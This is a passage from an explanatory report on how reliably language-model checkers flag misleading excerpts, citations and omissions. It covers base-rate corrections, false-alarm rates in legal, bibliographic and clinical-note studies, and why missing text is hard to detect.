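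A system that writes its answer first and then searches for supporting text falls between a neutral retriever and a debater. It isn't designed to mislead, but its search favours passages that agree with the answer. If the answer is wrong, the best match may well be a passage that seems to support it only when read out of context. The base rate of misleading excerpts could therefore be higher than for a system that retrieves first, though none of these studies compared the two.

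A developer who tests a checker on excerpts from debaters will see far higher precision than the checker would have on excerpts from a neutral retriever. The gap could be as large as in the earlier example, 94% versus 14%.

### Inferring the base rate from the flag rate

A developer who knows a checker's error rates can estimate π without reading every excerpt. Flags come from both misleading and sound excerpts, so the flag rate p, the share of all checked excerpts that are flagged, is:

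p = πd + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives:

π = (p − f) / (d − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if every excerpt were sound. The denominator adjusts for the misleading excerpts that the checker misses.

The checker in the earlier example flagged 5.75% of its excerpts. With d at 80% and f at 5%, the correction gives 0.75/75, or 1%, which is the true base rate in that example. The table shows the estimates that slightly different error rates would give for the same flag rate.

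| False-alarm rate (f) | d = 70% | d = 80% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 5.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

An error of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can change the estimated share of excerpts that are misleading from 1% to 0.3% or 1.7%, while an error of ten points in the detection rate changes it only slightly.

The correction also shows how uncertain the rates for deep-research snippets are. Suppose Hirsch and colleagues' judge caught 80% of the snippets that lacked context. If it raised no false alarms, the true rates would be 4.8% for AI-Q and 8.0% for MS-Agent. If it wrongly failed 3% of sound snippets, the true rates would be 1.0% and 4.4%. If it wrongly failed 3.8%, all of AI-Q's failures could be false alarms.

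Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. They recommend measuring the judge's error rates on a calibration set, a collection of items that people have also labelled. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty from that set as well as from the items under test. In the notation used here, and before a small-sample adjustment, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

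[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + π²d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²

N is the number of excerpts checked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and misleading excerpts in the calibration set. When π is small, the third term is close to zero, and uncertainty about the false-alarm rate usually contributes the most.

Suppose the example checker has run on 10,000 excerpts, and its error rates were estimated on 1,000 sound excerpts and 100 misleading ones. The estimate that 1% of excerpts are misleading then has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with there being no misleading excerpts. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate f, so checking another million excerpts would barely reduce the margin.

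If people instead read 1,000 randomly chosen live excerpts against their sources, they could estimate the misleading share directly, with a margin of about 0.6 points. The correction is therefore a poor substitute for a labelled sample when misleading excerpts are rare. It is most useful when someone has already measured f on a very large set of similar excerpts.

### When the correction fails

If nearly all flags are false alarms, the correction has to subtract two almost equal numbers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the language models that label rule-breaking content at Pinterest. At a base rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured positives false. Among a million items, a model would correctly label up to 1,000 as violations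 and wrongly label 999 others, so the measured rate would be about twice the true one.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate but applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the excerpt example, f is 5% and the measured rate is 5.75%, so f is 87% of the measured rate. The uncorrected figure would be useless, but the corrected one would depend almost entirely on how accurately the developer had measured f. If the developer used 6% for f when the true value was 5%, the estimated base rate would be negative.

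The correction also becomes unstable when d is close to f, because the checker then flags misleading and sound excerpts at almost the same rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting d − f, known as Youden's J, before relying on a corrected estimate. The variance of that estimate contains the factor 1/J², so halving J quadruples the variance. If d equals f, the flag rate gives no information about π.

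In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a checker that came close to this limit while monitoring an AI agent that took food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the checker's final verdict failed none of the conversations. With a flag rate of zero, the correction gives an estimate of zero or less. The final verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, so most of the defects could not affect it, even when the judge model had described them in its notes. The researchers also warn against combining rates for different units. Their detection rate of about 20% was the share of recurring problems that the checker found, while the correction needs the share of faulty turns that it flagged.

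Error rates from one collection may not apply to another. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased when the share of positives changes between the calibration set and the test, as long as d and f stay the same. Fiedler found large differences between models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. When Mistral Large judged the answers, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, applying a single set of error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that favoured the weaker one.

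The same problem could easily affect excerpts, because some collections contain more hard negatives than others. If a developer measured f on encyclopedia articles and then ran the checker on clinical trial reports, which had more harmless caveats, the correction would count the extra false alarms as misleading excerpts. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing their validation items from the same stream as the items they measure, with the same sampling method.

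## Why do checkers flag sound citations, and how often?

The calculations so far assume a false-alarm rate. In a context-expansion check, a false alarm occurs when the verifier accepts a sound excerpt on its own but rejects it after seeing more of the source. The verifier may be inconsistent, misread a harmless caveat, receive incomplete text, or get so many chances to reject the excerpt that it eventually does.

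No one seems to have published a false-alarm rate for checking quotations for misleading omissions. Most of the rates researchers reported in 2026 for related tasks fall between 4% and 70%. If 2% of quotations had misleading omissions, about five in six flags from even the best checkers would be wrong, excluding checkers that researchers designed together with the test.

### Noise between two verdicts

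A language model can give different verdicts on the same text. Because a context-expansion check compares two verdicts, it cannot distinguish a random change from one that the added text caused.

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) measured this noise on a similar task. The study compared two systems that answered questions about 24 research papers, one by retrieving passages from the papers and the other by browsing a wiki that a model had compiled from them. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each claim in the answers followed from the text it cited, labelling it supported, partial, contradicted or unsupported. When Cochran sent the same requests again, GPT-5.4 changed its label on 19 of 132 claims from the retrieval system (14%) and 24 of 241 from the wiki system (10%).

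Those shares include changes in every direction among four labels, so they are not false-alarm rates. But much less noise would make most flags wrong. Suppose 1,000 excerpts reach the comparison and 10 of them are misleading. If the verifier randomly withdraws support from 2% of the 990 sound ones, it raises about 20 false alarms. If it also catches eight of the misleading excerpts, only eight of its roughly 28 flags are correct, a precision of 29%, even though none of the false alarms come from misreading the source.

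Borderline excerpts are the most vulnerable to false flags. If a verifier accepts a sound excerpt on only half of its readings, the excerpt has a 50% chance of reaching the comparison and, if it does, a 50% chance of being flagged, whatever the added text says. A developer can measure this effect by giving the verifier the excerpt twice without the added text. If the verifier accepts it the first time but not the second, the difference is noise, because the text has not changed.

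### Harmless caveats and badly framed claims

Most sources contain limits and exceptions, so a longer text gives the verifier more sentences to mistake for contradictions. In the drug example, a strict verifier might reject the plain "yes" because of the harmless remark about patients over 70.

In Cochran's study, GPT-5.4 was stricter than human annotators. It had instructions to label a claim partial if any element of it went beyond the cited passages. Two annotators who did not write the study labelled 100 of the claims under the same definitions, and they agreed with each other in 94 cases on whether the claim was supported. GPT-5.4, after a correction described below, agreed with one annotator in 69 cases and with the other in 65. In every disagreement, the annotator had accepted the claim and GPT-5.4 had called it partial or, in a few cases, contradicted. Where the annotator was right,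 GPT-5.4's label was a false alarm.

A verifier can also mix up similar facts that appear close together. One answer correctly gave hazard ratios (a measure of relative risk) of 1.38 under one definition of a cardiovascular event and 1.37 under a broader one. GPT-5.4 compared the 1.38 with the 1.37 in the cited table and reported a contradiction. It no longer reported one when it reread the claim with the full passage.

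The wording of the claim can cause trouble too. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, describe three ways in which an accurate citation can look wrong to a classifier:

- The sentence includes material that the source was never meant to support, such as the citing author's own example.
- The sentence describes the source from outside, as in "Boyd and Ellison (2007) report that", and the model fails to connect those names with the paper in front of it.
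- The sentence combines several statements, and the model gives too much weight to one of them.

The team had GPT-5-mini rewrite claims to remove these problems, and tested the method on human-labelled citations in information science. Across 18 classifiers, the average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, improved by 12% for smaller text classifiers and 10% for generative models. Most of the gain came from better evidence, because the rewritten claims made better search queries, while the wording of the claim had a much smaller effect on the verdict. Because F1 reflects both misses and false alarms, the result doesn't show how many false alarms the rewriting prevented.

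A context-expansion check uses the same claim for both verdicts, which offers some protection against false alarms caused by bad wording. If the verifier rejects the claim because of its wording when given only the excerpt, the check ends without a flag. The wording causes a false alarm only if the verifier accepts the claim with the excerpt and rejects it with the longer text.

### Truncated passages and missing records

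Cochran's correction concerned a simpler fault. The scoring script had kept only the first 1,500 characters of cited passages before passing them to GPT-5.4. Passages from the retrieval system were about 2,500 characters long, so the cut affected 128 of its 132 cited claims. The wiki's excerpts were only about 430 characters, so none were cut.

In September 2026, Cochran had GPT-5.4 score the same claims again, once with the shortened passages and once with the full ones.

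| Passages given to GPT-5.4 | Labels changed from first run | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened, first run | – | 18.9% | 34.1% |
| Shortened, rerun | 19 of 132 | 22.7% | 36.4% |
| Full | 57 of 132 | 53.8% | 12.1% |

Supplying the full passages changed three times as many labels as the plain rerun, so noise explains only part of the difference. It also reversed which system had the larger share of supported claims. In the first version of the study, 40.2% of the wiki's claims had support, compared with 18.9% of the retrieval system's. With full passages, the retrieval system led by 53.8% to 41.5%.

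The human labels help confirm the cause. Both annotators accepted 14 claims from the retrieval system that GPT-5.4 had first labeled unsupported. For 13 of these, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after character 1,500. With the full passages, GPT-5.4 accepted ten of the 14 and labeled the other four partial.

The same fault could easily occur in a context-expansion check. Suppose the software replaces a short excerpt with the whole section around it, and a length limit then cuts off the end of that section. If the excerpt was near the end, the verifier receives text that no longer contains it. The check then finds no support for the answer and flags a material omission, although nothing in the source contradicts the answer. A string match on the exact text sent to the verifier would catch this.

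Checkers that search databases can make a related mistake by treating a missing record as evidence against a citation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested models on passages from US legal briefs. The test included 132 sound citations for which CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, returned no result. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and it confirmed 40 of the others by searching elsewhere.

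Automated checkers also flag real academic references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) rechecked 75 references that an automated pipeline had classed as hallucinated and found that eight were real. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, did the rechecking, so the count may itself contain errors. Some references had no match even before language models existed, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses the earlier rate of unmatched references as a baseline and counts only the excess as fabricated.

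### Many windows, many chances

A developer who doesn't know how much surrounding text to add might try several context windows, meaning different stretches of the source, and flag the excerpt if any of them changes the verdict. Each window is another opportunity for a false alarm. If each has an independent false-alarm chance q, the chance of at least one false alarm in k windows is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

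With 20 windows and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm in each, the overall false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. At a base rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, this lowers precision from 62% to 8%. Extra windows may also find more misleading excerpts, but even perfect detection would raise precision only to about 10%. To keep the overall rate at 0.5%, the developer would need about 0.025% per window, or one false alarm in 4,000 windows.

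The formula assumes independent errors, but errors on overlapping windows are probably correlated. A verifier that misreads a caveat in one window will often misread it in the next. The overall rate would then be between 0.5% and 9.5%.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In tests on bibliographic references, Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged 70% of valid references and Qwen3-235B wrongly flagged 53%. If their errors were independent, about 37% of the valid references would be flagged by both models. The reported counts imply that the overlap was about 48%.

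In the same tests, Kim and colleagues applied two rules to the results of lookups in three bibliographic databases. The false-alarm rate was 73% when any failed lookup triggered a flag, and 5% when a reference was flagged only if all three databases lacked it. Three independent databases would produce roughly these figures if each failed to match about 35% of real papers. The second rule missed more references that described a real paper incorrectly, because those papers often appeared in a database.

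The stricter rule would not work for separate context windows, since only one of them might contain the sentence about year two. It makes more sense for windows that grow outwards from the excerpt. Once a window includes the reversal, every larger one does too, so the verdict should stay changed. A random change would often disappear in the next window. None of these studies tested the rule on growing windows.

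### Rates for legal citations

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reports false-alarm rates when models read the source. A legal citation often names a case and a page as support for a statement. Verma gave each model a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation named no page. The model then said whether the source supported the statement and why.

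The citations came from US court opinions and lawyers' briefs. Verma treated the originals as sound and created faulty ones in three ways:

- **Unrelated case:** a citation from a different legal document replaced the original.
- **Neighbouring case:** another citation from earlier in the same document replaced it. Verma could do this only for court opinions, because the collection of briefs did not include the preceding paragraphs.
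- **Wrong page:** the case stayed the same, and only the page number changed.

Verma tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in fourteen configurations, because GPT-5.4 ran both with and without extended reasoning. On court opinions, the configurations caught 95–100% of the unrelated cases, 74–93% of the neighbouring cases and 37–61% of the wrong pages. They also flagged 4–44% of the sound citations.

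Wrong-page citations are the closest match to misleading excerpts, because they name the right source and its topic fits the claim. The table gives results on court opinions for six of the configurations, with Verma's basic prompt and a stricter one. The precision figures come from the earlier formula, not the study, and assume that 2% of citations name the wrong page and the rest are sound.

| Model | Basic prompt: d | f | Precision | Stricter prompt: d | f | Precision |
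|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 15% | 51.5% | 5.1% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% | 11% | 62.0% | 14.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 9% | 67.7% | 13.7% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 9% | 77.9% | 36.4% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 59.8% | 13.1% | 9% | 73.2% | 19.5% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 3% | 77.5% | 49.3% | 3% |

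GPT-4o with the basic prompt caught the most wrong pages of the fourteen configurations, but only about 3% of its flags would be correct. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest and would have the highest precision, at about 15%. If every faulty citation named an unrelated case instead of a wrong page, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch 99.2% of them and its precision would rise to 33%.

Verma's stricter prompt told the models to check that any quoted words appeared in the text and to judge the cited page instead of the whole case. It also added an example of a wrong page from the right case. On court opinions, detection of wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, and the false-alarm rate by 1 to 25 points. The ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate (d/f) fell for 13 of the 14 configurations, all but Claude Opus 4.6, so their precision would fall too. Verma concludes that the instructions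 made the models more suspicious of citations in general, but no better at telling sound ones from faulty ones.

Extended reasoning worked better, raising GPT-5.4's detection of wrong pages from 48.5% to 59.8% and lowering its false-alarm rate from 15.6% to 13.1%. At a base rate of 2%, precision would rise from 6% to 9%.

On briefs, the models caught 52–83% of wrong pages and flagged 5–52% of sound citations. The detection rates are less certain because at most 145 citations in the briefs included a page number.

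Some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct. Verma assumed that every original citation supported its statement, but authors make mistakes, as the studies of medical quotations show. Three legal analysts labelled a sample of 23 citations from each collection. On average, their labels matched Verma's 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. The sample is too small to show how much the mismatches affected the false-alarm rates, but for the models with the lowest rates, a few wrong labels among the original citations could make a large difference.

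Verma's instructions may have added some false alarms by encouraging models to flag ambiguous cases. Both prompts included the guidance that ambiguity generally suggests a citation does not support its statement.

Verma also examined the faulty citations that GPT-5 had accepted. In one, the citation for a quotation about reading statements in context pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 wrongly said that the page explicitly contained a sentence to that effect. It made this kind of false claim in about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations it missed. It seemed to accept a page because the topic was right, which could also lead a verifier to overlook a material omission.

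These rates come from a single verdict on each citation, while a context-expansion check compares two verdicts, one on the excerpt alone and one on the longer text. If a model consistently rejects a sound excerpt, it will do so on the first reading, and the excerpt will never reach the comparison. That could make the false-alarm rate lower than in Verma's tests, though the system might still lose good evidence. Noise and the longer text could also raise the rate, so Verma's figures can't be used to predict it for excerpts.

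### Rates for bibliographic records

Kim and colleagues' checkers assess only the details of a reference, not what the publication says. Among the independent tools, false-alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. A program that only checks whether a reference's digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code for a publication, leads anywhere had the lowest rate. It caught just 21.8% of the false references, so its precision at a base rate of 2% would be about 9%, compared with about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of these tools.

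Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised more false alarms when it had access to a lookup tool. In May 2026, it flagged 12.7% of valid references without tools and 43.1% when it could call bibtex-updater, the team's rule-based checker.

A two-stage design did much better. Bibtex-updater first labels each reference as verified, false or uncertain. Only the uncertain ones go to a language model, which can do up to five lookups. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as that model, the design caught 99.0% of the false references and flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. At a base rate of 2%, precision would be about 35%, more than twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

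Like bibtex-updater's own score, that result is an upper bound, because some of the tool's checks mirror the errors in the test. On a second set of references, the false-alarm rate was 5.8%. If the detection rate stayed at 99.0%, precision on that set would be about 26%.

The design would also be difficult to copy for excerpts, because no simple lookup can show whether the sentence after an excerpt changes the answer. For references, a database can confirm that a paper exists and who wrote it, which settles many of them before they reach a language model.

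These rates also depend on what counts as an error. Some of the false references cite a real paper but give the wrong venue or authors. If a conference did not count these mistakes as hallucinations, flags on them would become false alarms, and bibtex-updater alone would rank above the two-stage design.

Some researchers have confused precision with the detection rate. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models judged 100 references, half of them invalid, and were right only 38% of the time on average. The best model, ERNIE, flagged all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones (88%). *GhostCite* reports this as 100% precision, but 100% is the detection rate. Precision was 53%, because only 50 of the 94 flags were correct.

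### Newer models and unstable rates

Newer models don't always raise fewer false alarms. In Verma's tests on court opinions, the rate was 11.2% for GPT-4.1, 11.6% for GPT-5 and 15.6% for GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning.

In a June 2026 study, Liu and colleagues tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on legal citations. They ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with web search and access to CourtListener. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5, running in the researchers' own agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but 40.8% of its flags were correct. Because the two models ran in different agents, the results do not show how much of the difference is due to the newer model.

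Both precision figures depend on how many errors the researchers inserted. Half of the passages from briefs contained an inserted error, and about a quarter of all citations in the dataset were faulty. If only 2% of citations were faulty, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 17% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4% for GPT-5. These are rough estimates, because Liu and colleagues counted flagged pieces of text, and one citation can have several.

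A single model's false-alarm rate can also change over time. Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references through the same outside provider in May and September 2026, and the rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. At a base rate of 2%, with the detection rate held at September's 90.6%, that increase would lower precision from 20% to 11%. A developer who measured the rate only once would miss the change.

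Prompt wording also affects the false-alarm rate. In a smaller test with 150 references, a model's rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points across four versions of the prompt. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so such a test may show which model raises fewer false alarms even if developers can't rely on the rates themselves.

The collection of references tested can make an even larger difference. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of the valid references in the main test, but 75.9% of valid references to papers from 2024 and 2025. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to the papers being too recent for the model's training data. This should matter less for an excerpt checker, which is given the source text.

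When GPT-5.1 could call bibtex-updater, it flagged 47.0% of valid references in the main test but only 4.5% in a set of references that ChatGPT had written for literature reviews in many fields. The valid references in that set were all to journal articles that the tool could easily find, so GPT-5.1 rarely had to interpret a partial match.

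## Can checkers notice what has been left out?

A misleading excerpt is hard to catch because the problem is in the text that was left out. Language models are much better at spotting added or altered text than missing text. In a 2026 study of clinical notes, the two best methods caught 25% and 37% of the notes with an omission, and at a base rate of 2% most of their flags would be wrong. An excerpt checker has the advantage that a program can supply the missing text, but it still has to decide whether that text matters.

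### Why a gap is hard to see

A verifier can compare an added sentence with the source and point to the mismatch. An omission leaves no sentence to compare, so the verifier has to go through the source, work out what ought to have been included and check whether it was.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 69.6%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes.

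The researchers also tested three of the models by inserting lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines. On poems, all three scored about 99%. When lines were missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2%. The comparison favours insertions, because a line from the novels is conspicuous in a poem.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models weigh each part of their input. A gap is not part of the input, so the model has nothing to attend to. To test this, they marked each place where a line was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The result fits the explanation, though the markers also show the model where lines are missing and how many.

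F1 scores were lower when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for detecting rare omissions. Some of that drop may be the base-rate effect again, since F1 includes precision.

The test resembles comparing an excerpt with its source, because the model sees both texts. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Every copy had gaps, so the scores don't measure how often a model would report a gap in a complete document. The models also didn't have to decide whether a missing line mattered.

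### Omissions in clinical notes

AI scribes are programs that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. Developers often check the notes with a judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges detect omissions, using 500 pairs of notes. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy omits a fact that the transcript establishes, and in the other 202 it adds or alters something.

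Even creating an omission was difficult, because clinical notes repeat information. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

They tested eight judge designs on 495 of the pairs, using one GPT-family model without extended reasoning. The designs combined three choices: whether to ask only about the note's faithfulness to the transcript or also about its completeness, whether to ask for a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times.

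The first two columns of results give paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed copy below the clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns give the detection rate for omissions and the false-alarm rate, both measured when the judge sees a single note.

| Judge design | Added or altered | Omissions | d | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
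| Faithful? Yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithful? Yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithful and complete? Yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithful and complete? Yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithful? Score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithful? Score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Faithful and complete? Score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
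| Faithful and complete? Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design did much better on added or altered content than on omissions. Paired discrimination also overstates how well the judges would do in practice, because a working checker never has a clean version of the note for comparison. On single notes, no design flagged the flawed ones reliably more often than the clean ones. At a base rate of 2%, precision would be between 1% and 3% for all eight designs, so a flag would give almost no information about whether a note had an omission.

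Rewording the prompt, asking more often and running an automatic prompt optimiser did not produce a usable detector under the same settings. Fox and colleagues also tried the completeness instruction on 300 texts that physicians had labelled for errors, none of which were omissions. The instruction raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge flagged more texts without getting better at telling good ones from bad ones, much as it did with Verma's stricter prompt for legal citations.

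A Gemini-family judge showed the same gap between omissions and other errors. But one of its two designs flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and only 1% to 4% of clean ones, so the failure on single notes depends partly on the model.

Human reviewers may not share the weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers on the notes in their own study.

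### Checking fact by fact

The question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to look up. "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" does. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that turns the first kind of question into many of the second:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
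3. The judge reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The pipeline searches the note again for each absent fact. It reverses the verdict only if it can quote the words that state the fact.

It then flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The prompt optimiser independently produced a prompt based on the same idea, which told the judge to list the important facts and then check the note for each. This didn't work when the judge couldn't reason before answering, but with extended reasoning it completed the whole check in a single call. Fox and colleagues ran the prompt three times per note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10 out of 10.

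Much of the improvement comes from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. On a held-out set of 151 pairs, an ordinary judge reached a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which asked for separate verdicts, reached 0.786.

Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Clean notes scored 95.3% for coverage and flawed ones 92.9%. With the false-alarm rate held at 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

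The benchmark may favour this approach because Fox and colleagues also built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts. They designed the pipeline themselves and build evaluation tools commercially. However, a separate fact-by-fact method with different prompts reached 0.801 on the same pairs. A physician who didn't know which verdicts came from the pipeline also sided with it on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, but that physician was one of the study's authors.

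### More omissions found, less reliable flags

The single call had a higher detection rate on the 293 notes with omissions, while the pipeline had a lower false-alarm rate on the 112 clean notes. The table shows how each would perform on 10,000 notes if 200 of them (2%) had an omission.

| Method | d | f | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 49 | 265 | 16% |
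| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 74 | 608 | 11% |

The single call would find 25 more flawed notes than the pipeline and raise 343 more false alarms. Its detection rate is 1.5 times the pipeline's, but its false-alarm rate is 2.3 times as high, so its flags are less likely to be correct.

That ranking is based on very few false alarms, three for the pipeline and seven for the single call. The 95% confidence interval for f is 0.9% to 7.6% for the pipeline and 3.1% to 12.3% for the single call. With the detection rates held fixed, precision could be from 6% to 36% for the pipeline and from 6% to 20% for the single call. On the smaller held-out set, each method wrongly flagged one of 47 clean notes, and the single call would have had the higher precision.

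Each flag from the pipeline includes the missing fact and its severity, while the single call's flag is only a score below 10. The pipeline costs about ten times as much, at 45 cents a note compared with 4.6 cents.

Both methods missed nearly all omissions when the note mentioned the same fact elsewhere. In 57 of the flawed notes, the main statement of a fact was gone but a second mention remained, usually under another heading. The pipeline flagged none of these notes and the single call flagged four. Less information is lost here, but a clinician who reads only the relevant section would still miss the fact.

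### What happened on real notes

Each flawed note in the benchmark lacks one chosen fact, while real notes are incomplete in many places. Fox and colleagues therefore ran both methods on 261 notes from *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial AI scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174.

The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. At a base rate of 2%, precision would be about 4% for both. A scribe checker's precision would be higher, because 87 of the 565 notes in the companion study (15%) had verified omissions.

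Some of these false alarms were probably correct flags, because the panel could have overlooked omissions. The pipeline marked 2.0 facts as absent per real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. The measured false-alarm rates are therefore upper bounds.

Lowering the single call's threshold to flag only scores below 8 gave a detection rate of 32.2% and a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. At a base rate of 2%, that would restore precision to about 11%. But the threshold was chosen using the same notes as the rates, so it might do worse on new ones.

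A checker can also flag a flawed note without identifying the omission that makes it flawed. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission. For 34 of those 45, an automatic comparison of wording matched a fact the pipeline named to the omission the panel had verified. For the other 11, the pipeline may have named a different fact, perhaps one that mattered less.

### Reviewers that add what isn't missing

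A model can appear good at finding omissions if it reports them everywhere. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this with answer keys, which list all the acceptable answers to a question. The reviewing model saw a complete key, a key with two wrong entries added, or a key with two correct entries removed, and could then delete or add entries.

Some keys listed synonyms for a given meaning, taken from the WordNet dictionary. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of the reviewer's "unnecessary" additions could have been right. The other keys avoided this problem because they listed which of 15 words met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter, and the reviewer could see all 15 words.

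The table gives GPT-5.1's results. The columns for complete keys show how often it made an unnecessary change.

| Type of key | Wrong entries found | Complete keys with deletions | Missing entries found | Complete keys with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that meet a rule | 94.3% | 64.0% | 63.6% | 54.4% |
| Synonyms | 85.8% | 65.4% | 56.9% | 84.2% |

GPT-5.1 found 63.6% of the missing words on the rule-based keys, but it also added words to 54.4% of the complete keys. Chen and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first, which leaves a difference of 9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 30 points for wrong entries.

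The subtraction is harsh, because the model had to name the right word to get credit for a missing entry, while any added word counted as a false alarm. But the false-alarm rates are damaging even without the subtraction. If 2% of keys were incomplete and a checker treated every added word as a flag, fewer than 4% of the flagged keys would be incomplete, even if the checker caught every incomplete key.

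A larger model did not solve the problem. Qwen2.5 72B found 37.5% of the missing synonyms, while the 14B version found 14.8%. But the 72B model also added an average of 5.5 words to keys that were already complete, compared with 1.2 for the 14B version.

Chen and colleagues argue that part of the difficulty is logical. A reviewer can test any entry on the list, but it can test a missing one only after thinking of it. Even a reviewer that never misjudged an entry couldn't be sure the list was complete unless it had considered every possible entry or knew how many the list should contain.

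### What carries over to excerpts

A program can list every sentence that the system left out of an excerpt, so the checker doesn't have to identify them itself. Models did poorly on that task in *AbsenceBench*.

A context-expansion check also makes the omission look like an overstatement, which is closer to the added or altered content that judges detect well. In the drug example, the claim that the drug lowers mortality looks overstated once the sentence about year two is included.

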